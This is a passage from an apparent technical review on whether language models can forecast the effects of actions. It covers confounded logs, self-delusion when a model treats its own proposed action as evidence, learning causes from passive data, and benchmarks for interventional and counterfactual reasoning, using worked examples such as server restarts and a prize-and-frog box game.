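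Igoe and colleagues found some support for this argument when they trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Measured by the Brier score, it kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. Its probabilities stayed on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The scale may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true.

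Interpolation is a legitimate way to forecast, and readers of trial reports should use it. But none of these studies sorted interventions by how closely they resemble earlier ones and compared the forecast errors, so it is unclear how different a new intervention can be before interpolation becomes unreliable.

### An action that few people have written about

An AI agent may propose something new in a way that these experiments were not, such as running several commands in an untried order on a system that exists at only one company. The model may have learned from manuals and threads what each command does, but nobody has published a trial of the combination, and no training text describes the details of that system.

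The study by Bansal and colleagues comes closest to this case, because an AI came up with the changes. Its results may be too favourable, since people have written a great deal about machine learning and the predictors saw the current code, its score and the proposed edit. Even so, accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, and a reviewer could not have told from the overall average which kind of task a new proposal resembled.

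A fuller description of the new case may improve the model's forecast. In Vivalt's data, forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer plans, although those studies may have been easier to predict. A reviewer can at least give the model the system's configuration and the exact commands, then ask which reports its forecast relies on and how the new case differs from them. If the model can cite only the general purpose of a command, its forecast is a guess about the mechanism.

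Developers can also create the missing reports by recording what an agent's actions did and training a model on the results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models (8 billion parameters) trained on past benchmark results were better than frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would perform better. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies outside the training data. In both cases, the models were tested on the same general kind of question they were trained on. If an agent's past actions were not randomised, its records could also be confounded.

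Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare harm. For an accident that happens once in 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.032, so Astra's median error of 0.053 SD is 0.17 percentage points. With an error of that size, a model could predict that an action leaves the risk at 0.1% when the true risk is 0.27%, nearly three times as high.

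## Models that treat their own proposed action as evidence

At the first server company, the outage risk is 0.283 after a restart an engineer chose and 0.096 after one imposed from outside. Self-delusion is the error of applying the higher figure to an action the model chose itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with a game small enough to work through in full.

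### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. Each is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, and let a be the box that someone opens.

When the model watches the expert open box 1, it is right to predict a prize. By Bayes' rule,

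P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1

When the model has to choose a box itself, it imitates the expert. Its records show the expert opening each box half the time, so the model picks at random and gets, say, box 1. If it conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, the same calculation predicts a prize with probability 1. It would predict the same for box 2.

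The mistake is in the term P(a = 1 | θ = 1) = 1, which describes the expert. The model picked box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize was, so

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

Any rule for choosing that ignores θ gives the same answer, because the probability it assigns to the choice cancels. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. For example, a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

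The calculation depends on knowing whether the boxes were filled before or after the choice. If someone filled them after seeing the choice, and always put the prize in the chosen one, a prediction of 1 would be right for the model's choices too, and the records would be the same as if the boxes had been filled first.

### How the error grows in a rollout

In a rollout, the model's earlier actions stay in its input, so the false evidence accumulates. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best.

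Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. This should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.75/0.25 = 3. But a model that treats its own pull as an expert's choice also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so each failure doubles them. In one run, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, got five rewards from it, and never tried the best arm. It also settled on a wrong arm in another of its three runs. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, it settled on the best arm in all three runs.

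The same thing can happen in a forecast about servers. At the first company, seeing an engineer decide to restart a server multiplies the odds that it has a fault by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Suppose a plan restarts one server three times, any fault persists throughout, and engineers would use the same rule to decide on each restart. A model that treats the planned restarts as engineers' decisions would raise the probability of a fault from 20% to 69%, then 95%, then 99%, although the plan itself is no reason to change it from 20%.

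Unlike a proposed action, a predicted observation can be treated as evidence within a rollout. If the model samples a frog with the right probability, the rollout can continue as if the frog were real, and many rollouts together will cover the possibilities. A self-deluded model never samples the frog, so its rollouts will never test any part of the plan that deals with one.

In ordinary text, a model's actions are the words it writes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its output, the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper, because people who name an author usually know who it was. Similarly, a model that starts a forecast by guessing the cause of an alarm could then treat its guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues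 expect the effect to be small when the input contains a lot of information about the hidden facts, and large when the input is ambiguous.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured a related effect. They had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history. Here the false inference is that the writer is prone to mistakes, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

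Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The models could ignore them because the prompt still contained all the numbers, but in a rollout the earlier predictions may be the only record of the current state. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of text harmed this kind of record, a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step, far more than it harmed the processing of the current step.

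### Factual and counterfactual training signals

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on histories that contain its own actions, with a different error signal for each kind of prediction. For observations, the signal is factual. The environment responds to what the model did, and the loss is −log P(o), where o is the observed outcome. In the box game, the model opens boxes without knowing θ and finds a frog half the time, so training moves its predicted probability of a frog to 0.5.

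The training signal for actions is counterfactual. The model predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss is −log P(expert's action). This trains the model to predict the expert's choice, while its history records the action the model took.

This requires an expert who knows the hidden state and can respond to situations the model creates. Stored demonstrations are not enough. If the expert in a record opened box 2 and the model picks box 1, the rest of the record no longer applies. Switching to a record that starts with box 1 brings the bias back, because the prize was in box 1 in all of those records. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem persists even if the dataset contains every possible sequence.

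A model that only predicts consequences doesn't need the expert's answers, because those train only the choice of actions. It needs only real outcomes of actions that someone chose without the hidden information.

Mixing random actions into the demonstrations can reduce confounding. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this in three simulated coordination tasks, where the agents' hidden intentions confound the data. As the share of random actions rose, the error in evaluating unfamiliar policies fell, by up to two orders of magnitude for adversarial ones. But Ghosh assumes that intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, whereas in the box game the hidden state determines the outcome directly. If 20% of the recorded choices in that game are random, the opened box contains the prize in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of cases.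 A model that can't tell which choices were random will predict 90%, so the log has to mark the random choices.

Marking also fits the advice of Ortega and colleagues to treat an observed symbol x and its imposed version do(x) as two different symbols. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues more generally that ordinary conditional probability can answer interventional questions if the model represents the observed and intervened settings separately.

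### Further training on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that self-delusion also decreases without an expert if the model trains on its own attempts and their real results. They test this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches are the same in every game, and the other five vary. The experts in the training games know all 15 settings, so a model that learns from them predicts that the lock will open once it has flipped the last switches.

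The researchers measured the gap between this expectation and the truth as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the divergence from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of games in which the model found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The training corrected the forecast, which a reviewer needs, but did not supply the missing information.

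They also identify a second error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden cause is the skill of whoever is acting. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a diamond followed by any heart always loses, and starting with a heart wins half the time. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond. Among their winning games, the share that start with a diamond is

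(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

A model that learned from these players and imitates the winners therefore usually starts with a heart, although it could guarantee a win by always choosing diamonds. Repeatedly retraining it on its own winning games raises the share of diamond starts to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy if the initial model gives every action some probability. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

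A reviewer who asks only about the first step of a plan can run into the same error. The forecast then averages over what people usually did after that step, so the question should include the plan's remaining steps.

Retraining works because the environment supplies the outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output is simply added to its training text, learning from it confirms the model's delusions. When an action is irreversible, the reviewer may want to avoid collecting real outcomes, so the remaining option is to change the wording of the question.

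### How to ask about an intervention

The question "What happens after this plan is carried out?" can also mean "In what kind of world would someone carry out this plan?" *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) draws a similar distinction between two readings of what-if questions. One reading keeps the background conditions fixed and changes the action, while the other changes the background conditions to explain the action.

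*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a predictive model given a prompt infers the states of the world most likely to have produced that prompt. In the paper's example, a model observes Evan Hubinger moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he wants to be near family or, if it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, that there was an earthquake. Similarly, a model could infer an emergency from a plan to shut down a database at 3 a.m.

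Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem in simulated shopping. A prompt that states a product's price can mean that someone set the price at that level or that it happened to be at that level. Expected demand differs between the two cases, so no model can answer correctly for both from the same prompt. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini about 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When the stated price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for a competing product and for the customer's last purchase. Simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell, while demand among about 1,000 real people fell throughout.

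Stating the situation first can remove the ambiguity. In the box game, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction once the model is given the prize's location. As with logs, the description needs to cover only what drove the choice of action. *WhatIf* (2026) proves this for robots' world models.

However, adding more detail can also make predictions worse. With 14 demographic facts about each customer, the mean absolute error of Gui and Toubia's predicted purchase probabilities was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but with 30 facts it was 0.193. This is probably because a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought the cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. A reviewer should therefore state what people normally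 check before taking the action, such as alarms and health checks for a restart, and leave out other details.

Another option is to tell the model how the action was chosen. When Gui and Toubia explained in the prompt that the price was drawn at random, the error fell for every model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. They also gave the price range and asked the model to act as an expert forecaster instead of a customer, so mentioning randomisation may not account for the whole reduction.

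Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that the wording matters. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on survey data mixed with irrelevant Amazon purchase records, without labeling the source of either. Its error on new product categories was 0.233 with the ordinary question and 0.126 when the question described the experiment. Describing the experiment during training as well lowered the error only slightly, to 0.120. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cautions that revealing the design may change the psychological processes that the model simulates, but this is not a concern when the forecast is about a server.

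When a reviewer compares alternatives by giving the model the same description and changing only the action, the state does not stay fixed, as Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, two health-coaching agents talk to simulated users who both start as a 30-year-old man. If one agent discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start simulating its user as a serious athlete. The two forecasts then describe different people, just as the restarted servers in the log differed from the others. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that even a one-word edit to a prompt changes more than the intended variable, and suggests checking that the result holds across different wordings.

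Lin and colleagues tested for drift with negative controls, questions about facts that the action cannot change. They asked simulated users about their race, citizenship and politics after different treatments, and the answers differed by treatment for most of the models. Adding the user's region, income, education and marital status sometimes increased the differences. Adding answers to questions specific to the experiment usually reduced them, which supports choosing details for their relevance.

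For a restart, the question could include the facts that the server has passed its health checks and that no engineer has reported a fault, along with anything the AI system saw that led it to propose the restart. It could also specify that a coin toss decides whether the restart goes ahead, and request the outage risk with and without the restart. Gui and Toubia, and Lin and colleagues, studied simulated people, so it is a conjecture that this wording also improves forecasts about machines.

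A negative control can test whether a model treats its proposed action as evidence. The reviewer asks the model how likely it is that the server had a fault before the decision, once with the restart and once without. The answers should match because the decision cannot change the past, but a model that has learned only from the first company's log would answer 69% with the restart and 3% without. Equal answers are weaker evidence that the model is free of this error, because it may have changed its estimate of some other fact that the reviewer did not ask about.

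## What training on passive data can teach about causes

A model can correctly answer a question about a cause's effect only if training has taught it that effect or a way to work it out. Most of that training is passive, meaning the model predicts records and texts without acting. Researchers disagree about whether a large enough model can learn causes this way.

### The dispute about scale

The pessimistic argument is that training rewards a model for predicting its data, and if the data omit a confounder, the confounded pattern is the best available prediction. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, made this case with an example about ice cream. One of the replies, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, quotes the example and disputes it. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

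In the example, people wearing shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time on sunny days and 25% of the time on other days. The model's data records what people wear but not the weather. Suppose that 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny in one town, and 20% are in another. The correct probabilities that someone in shorts buys ice cream are then 77% and 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, without town labels, predicts 57.5%, which is wrong in both. More data from the same towns won't change this. Adding town labels would correct both predictions, but it still wouldn't show whether putting on shorts makes anyone want ice cream.

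One objection in the reply is that a neural network can infer variables that nobody recorded. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream tend to occur together, the network can represent something like sunny weather that explains all three. Defenders of the post answered that a model can guess at such a variable but can't confirm the guess without labels or interventions. Both points are right. Traces of a hidden cause do reduce the error, as Song and Cai found with their proxy variable, but no amount of inference could distinguish the two server companies, because their logs are identical.

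A varied corpus can contain information that a single log lacks. Suppose the first company has a sister company with the same kind of servers and the same share of faults, but its engineers restart only 50% of the faulty servers and 5% of the sound ones. In the sister company's log, outages follow 29% of restarts and 14% of the other incidents, so restarts look harmful there too. But the first company restarts servers in 26% of incidents and has outages in 12.6%, while the sister company restarts them in 14% and has outages in 15.9%. Comparing the two companies therefore suggests that restarts help.

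This comparison works only if the companies differ only in their engineers' habits and the model can infer which company each record came from. If it can't, the two logs merge into one and the ambiguity returns. Web text often includes clues to its source, such as a company's name or a site's style, so a language model may be better able to learn about causes than the ice cream example suggests. It is much harder to know whether the companies differ in other ways.

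Another optimistic argument is that compression favors the true explanation. A model that uses shorts to predict ice cream has to store exceptions for runners and for people who have no clean trousers, whereas sunny weather explains many patterns at once. As models grow and compress their data better, fewer explanations remain competitive, and the true one should be among them. This works only if the true explanation compresses the data better than its rivals, but for the two server companies, the rival explanations predict the log equally well.

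The dispute is also about what passive data contain. Pearl's claim that prediction alone yields only associations applies to systems that learn only from observations. Butkus (2025) accepts the theory but disputes the conclusion for language models, because their passive training text describes interventions and causal inferences. On this view, a model can learn some causes from reports of experiments. The open question is how well training on such text leads to correct predictions. To find out, researchers have trained models on data whose causes they control.

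### When the data distinguish a cause from its companion

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested directly whether scale reduces causal confusion in imitators. They began with a small version of the brake-light problem that de Haan and colleagues had described. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the driver braked in the previous step, and three columns of random noise. It learns from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The measure of success is

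c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that treats the two situations alike scores 0. One that brakes with probability 0.99 in the first and 0.01 in the second scores about 4.6. All the networks with nonlinear layers approached the correct rule, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the problem.

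The networks could succeed because the data distinguish the obstacle from the light. The light is still off when an obstacle appears and the driver brakes, and still on when the obstacle disappears and the driver stops braking. A rule that predicts braking from the light is therefore wrong twice per obstacle, while a rule based on the obstacle is never wrong. The compression argument holds here because the true cause predicts the records best.

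Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. The models received both the screen and the player's earlier actions, so they could repeat the last action. To measure how much a model relied on the screen, the researchers replaced some video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much its predicted actions changed. The change was generally greater with larger models and larger datasets, except with the smallest dataset.

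The score shows that a model uses the picture, but not that it uses the right parts. It also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. The main reason not to apply the result to the server log is that the log has no field for the fault, whereas the obstacle was on the screen.

### Learning how to experiment

A model that can't learn an effect from its data might still learn how to discover it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model can do this when its training data include someone else's experiments.

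Their argument starts with an expert who always sets each variable of a system in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. An imitator can easily learn the first part because the sequence is always the same, and repeating it on a new system gives the imitator the information it needs about that system. The second part is choosing an action based on the results, and nothing in principle prevents a model from learning this from examples too.

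Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal structure in every episode. An agent could explore with five interventions, and then had to maximize a given variable. It learned only by imitating recorded episodes. In the recordings, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although the two could be correlated through common causes. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent still obtained close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used correlations. Further tests showed that the agent needed to intervene in the new system, not just observe it.

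In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent learned to do the same, even for combinations of variables it had never seen tested.

These results are compatible with Ortega and colleagues' warning about imitating an expert with private knowledge. Here, unlike in the box game, the record includes the expert's experiments, so the imitator can see the evidence behind the expert's later choices. A collection of debugging sessions should therefore teach more about finding causes if it includes the checks an engineer ran as well as the final fix.

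An agent can learn a strategy for finding effects without knowing the effects themselves. At the start of a test episode, the agent did not know that D affected E and could not have predicted the result of changing D until it tried. Similarly, a language model that has read many trial reports may recommend assigning the next 1,000 restarts by coin toss, without being able to predict the result. This is useful if someone can run the trial, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to approve or refuse an irreversible action now, because the strategy yields an answer only after somebody has acted.

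Being able to act doesn't guarantee that a model will learn causes either. In *CausalGame* (2026), frontier agents that could run experiments still failed to identify hidden confounders, and more computing power for reasoning didn't consistently help.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also studied a case in which the training data could not reveal the cause. Agents had to pick up one of several objects, and the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three features could have been the reason for the reward. During training, the agents also learned to predict a written explanation of each result. When the three features later pointed to different objects, agents whose explanations had mentioned shape chose the object with the unique shape, and agents whose explanations had mentioned texture chose the one with the unique texture.

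The explanations specified which feature to use, which the rewards had left open, and text is full of explanations. But the agents relied on whichever feature the explanations named, and they could not check the explanations against the data. A language model trained on engineers' incident reports could learn the wrong cause in the same way if the reports wrongly blame restarts for outages. Explanations can therefore remove confounding only if the people who wrote them knew the cause.

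Lampinen and colleagues tried a similar game, described in words, on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the reward depended on one of two features, while in the test game it depended on a third. The model could choose experiments, interpret the results and pick the right object, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected the best of ten prompts for each condition by trying them on other games, so the result shows what such a model can do with a good prompt, not how it would usually behave.

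They stress that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and that active training will generally produce more robust strategies. Their causal systems were also small, with few possible experiments.

### When observations override experiments

Descriptions of interventions may be what makes passive data useful. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether adding more of them to the training data would solve the problem. The study trained small language models from scratch on records from artificial worlds, each with 5 to 12 variables whose causal relationships are known. Each prompt supplies a few records from one world and asks what value Y would take in that world if someone set X to a given number.

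For the test, Xun chose 50 worlds in which a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y. The server log has the same structure, because restarts appear harmful but help. Xun asked each model about five values of X, fitted a line through the answers and divided its slope by the true slope. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a negative ratio means the model has the direction of the effect wrong.

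Three models with about 26 million parameters learned only from questions about interventions, but with different evidence in their prompts. Each received the same kind of evidence in the test:

| Evidence in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction | Mean slope relative to the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
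| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The failure with observations alone is unsurprising, given the hidden confounder. Most pairs of variables in the training worlds had no such confounder, so following the correlation was a good guess on average. The result in the second row is more worrying, because those prompts included interventions on X whose results supported the correct answer.

The models in the table differ in their training as well as their prompts, so the table can't show which of the two caused the errors. Xun's erasure test separates them by deleting the observations from the prompts of the model trained on mixed evidence, without further training. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, and its mean slope rose from −0.09 to 0.56 of the true value. It had therefore learned to use interventions, but the observations in the prompt kept it from using them.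 Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations did not help.

The effect also grew with the number of observations. With four interventions in the prompt, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two, and 17 with four. Prompt length alone doesn't explain this, because in another comparison the model was right in 16 of 33 worlds with four real observations, and in 25 when Xun replaced their values with zeros.

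### Separating errors from noise

Some wrong answers are unavoidable because the evidence is noisy. Each intervention record is a single draw, and a line fitted to four draws can slope the wrong way by chance. Xun simulated a perfect reader that always fits the best line to the interventions it sees. With one set of evidence per question, it got the direction wrong 26% of the time. Averaging its predictions from eight independent sets reduced this error rate to 9%, or four to five worlds in 50.

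All the figures in the table use this averaging. The 4 wrong directions with interventions alone match what a perfect reader would produce, but 19 and 29 are far too many to be due to noise. Anyone who tests a world model on a few experimental records needs a similar calculation, because without it a perfect model could appear to be wrong about a quarter of the effects.

The 41 correct answers are less impressive than they look because the effect was positive in every training world and in all 50 test worlds, so a model could score well by assuming that raising X always raises Y. Xun found signs of this bias using problems adapted from CLadder, a set of causal reasoning questions with both positive and negative effects. The two models trained with interventions in their prompts predicted a positive effect for nearly all of these problems, while the model trained with only observations did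 not show this bias.

Xun then retrained the two biased models on worlds with randomly chosen signs. On new worlds of the same kind, the model that saw only interventions reached a mean slope of 0.74 of the true value, so it could infer the direction from the evidence instead of relying on the shortcut. With observations added, the slope was −0.06. The bias towards positive answers remained on the CLadder problems, which were unlike the training worlds.

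### More training and a larger model

Xun also varied the share of training questions that concerned interventions from 0 to 100%, with only observations in the prompt. The share of correct directions stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, with no upward trend, while the predicted effects grew larger in the wrong direction. The final training losses were similar in all six runs and so did not reveal these differences.

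Longer training did not reliably help either. In one run with mixed evidence, the mean slope fell from 0.17 of the true value at 12,000 steps to −0.27 at 20,000, when training ended. This is evidence against a simple version of the compression argument. Training to improve the average prediction favoured the correlation, because the correlation gave the right answer to most training questions and the confounded cases were too rare to outweigh them.

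To see whether size matters, Xun trained versions with 0.93 billion parameters. The model with mixed evidence got the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave a readable answer, compared with 3 of 50 for the model with interventions only. However, the interventions-only model had a low error rate partly because its answers were nearly flat in 33 worlds, meaning it predicted almost no effect. It was right in only 14, down from 41 for the small version. When flat answers are excluded, the mixed-evidence model was wrong 54% of the time and the interventions-only model 18%, so including observations still led to more wrong directions.

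The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of scale in general. Both sizes trained for the same number of steps, and the larger models may have needed more training or different settings. The small and large models also often made errors in different worlds. Of the 17 worlds that the small mixed-evidence model got wrong and the large one could answer, the large one got 6 wrong, about as many as expected by chance.

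### Combining facts learned separately

Xun's models had to infer an effect from records in the prompt. Language models in ordinary use also rely on what they learned in training. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) recreates this by fine-tuning existing language models on written examples from generated worlds with a known causal graph and simple logical rules. Because the worlds were invented, the models could not have read the answers elsewhere.

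The models learned individual mechanisms. They also coped with changes in how often situations occurred, as long as the training text included some examples of the new conditions. They struggled to join mechanisms into new causal chains, to handle new kinds of scenario, and to use what they had learned in one task for a related one. The paper concludes that the models store local causal facts without forming an accurate causal model of the whole world.

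An AI agent's plan often depends on chains of cause and effect. One manual may state that a restart empties a server's cache, and another that an empty cache sends every request to the database. A model could have learned both facts and still fail to predict that restarting ten servers at once will overload the database. Prompting it to write out each step may help, but only if it recalls the right facts.

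The training method can also matter. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about causal graphs: reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and supervised training on examples. Reinforcement learning generalised better only for some combinations of model size and level of question (association, intervention or counterfactual).

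### From small models to frontier systems

Experiments on small models trained from scratch can show what is possible, and one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Lampinen and colleagues provided one to the claim that passive training can never teach a model to find new causes, and Xun provided one to the claim that adding interventions to the training data always corrects the direction of predicted effects. Such experiments can also rule out explanations that are hard to exclude for a released model. If a frontier model correctly predicts a drug's effect, it may have read the result, reasoned it out or guessed by assuming that drugs usually help. In an invented world, the model can't have read the result, and researchers can vary the signs of the effects to detect guessing.

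These experiments can't show how often a frontier model makes the same errors. Xun's models had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and answered immediately. A frontier model has been trained on textbook accounts of confounding, can reason at length before answering, and can be told in plain words which records come from an experiment. Any of these differences might prevent observational data from overriding experimental data. But frontier models also learn from far messier data, in which confounded records are seldom labeled.

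A reviewer can check for this error with a version of the erasure test. The model forecasts the risk of an outage twice, first from the report of the first company's coin-toss trial, then with the company's ordinary log from the same period added to the prompt. The log describes the same servers, so it gives no reason to change the trial's figure of 0.096 for a restart. If the forecast moves towards 0.283, the model is relying on the correlation, and the reviewer should leave the log out of the prompt.

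## Testing language models on interventions and counterfactuals

The erasure test checks a single forecast. To judge whether a model can forecast the effects of actions, a reviewer needs many questions with known answers. If the questions are poorly chosen, a model can score well without predicting any effect.

### What a valid test needs

A test needs answers that are known to be correct. They can come from a mechanism that the test's builders wrote, which gives the exact effect when run with the action imposed, or from a real experiment. The model must also not have read the answers, so builders invent new systems or use results published after the model was trained.

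A test of causal reasoning needs enough questions on which correlation and causation give different answers. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals from random causal graphs and found that a calculation from a lower level of the causal hierarchy answered 57.9% of them correctly. To detect such intervention questions, they deleted the arrows leading out of the action and checked whether any remaining path carried an association between the action and the outcome. If no path does, P(y | a) equals P(y | do(a)), and a model that ignores confounding gets the question right. They then discarded many of these questions.

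Scores also need a baseline, because some tests reward guessing. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) had models reconstruct causal graphs from observations and a limited number of interventions. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% on a measure of correctly directed arrows, while randomly drawn graphs scored 23.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. The paper presents these results as a check of the benchmark rather than a judgment of the models. A model can also gain points from a pattern in the answers, as Xun's models did by assuming that every effect was positive.

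Evaluators should report scores for association, intervention and counterfactual questions separately, because a model can have a good average score and still fail on the type of question that matters to the reviewer.

### One question at each level

Consider a machine with three lights called dax, fep and wug. The names mean nothing, so the model can't rely on anything it has read. Dax is on in half of all cycles. Fep comes on in 80% of the cycles with dax on and in 20% of the others. Wug then comes on with these probabilities:

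| | Fep on | Fep off |
|---|---|---|
| Dax on | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dax off | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An association question asks how likely wug is to be on in a cycle with fep on. Dax is on in 80% of those cycles, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. With fep off, the probability is 0.34, so fep and wug tend to come on together.

An intervention question is about how likely wug is to come on if someone switches fep on by hand. Dax is then on in only half of the cycles, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If someone switches fep off by hand, the probability is 0.55, so switching fep on makes wug less likely to come on.

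In a counterfactual question, the model is told that fep was off and wug was on in one cycle, and has to give the probability that wug would have come on if fep had been on. As in the server example, suppose each cycle has a random number between 0 and 1 that stays the same whether fep is on or off, and wug comes on if the number is below the probability in the table. Among cycles with fep off, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% have dax and wug both on, and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% have wug on without dax. Wug would also have come on with fep on in two thirds of the first group (0.6/0.9) and half of the second (0.1/0.2). These are 12% and 8% of the cycles with fep off, so the answer is (0.12 + 0.08) / (0.18 + 0.16) = 0.59.

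The three answers differ, so a wrong answer can show which calculation the model did. If fep came on at random, the first two answers would both be 0.35, and the item could not distinguish a model that understands interventions from one that doesn't.

Early tests started a debate about whether language models reason about causes or only repeat causal statements. CLadder (2023) poses template questions at all three levels, and Corr2Cause (2024) asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) recounts both sides of the debate. Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" in 2023, while Kıcıman and colleagues reported 92% accuracy on counterfactual questions, though these used common-sense and synthetic scenarios. Both could be right, since a model can answer familiar questions from recall. Dai and colleagues point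 out that some CLadder questions are ambiguous or leave out necessary information, which also makes its scores hard to interpret.

A language model can score high on these tests by calculating an effect from a mechanism given in the question, recalling a published effect, or predicting what an unfamiliar action will do. The last ability matters most to a reviewer and is the hardest to test.

### Calculating from a known structure

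The questions that Dai and colleagues kept include every probability needed to answer them. On these questions, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 53% accuracy for association, 46% for intervention and 39% for counterfactuals. It is a small model, and newer ones do much better on related tasks.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models as data analysts. Each task includes a story that describes how the variables affect one another, a table of data generated from a hidden causal model, and a question at one of the three levels. The models can write and run code, and a program marks their answers. There are two exams, one with 100 tasks modelled on real datasets and one with 200 harder tasks, most of which have badly distorted measurements.

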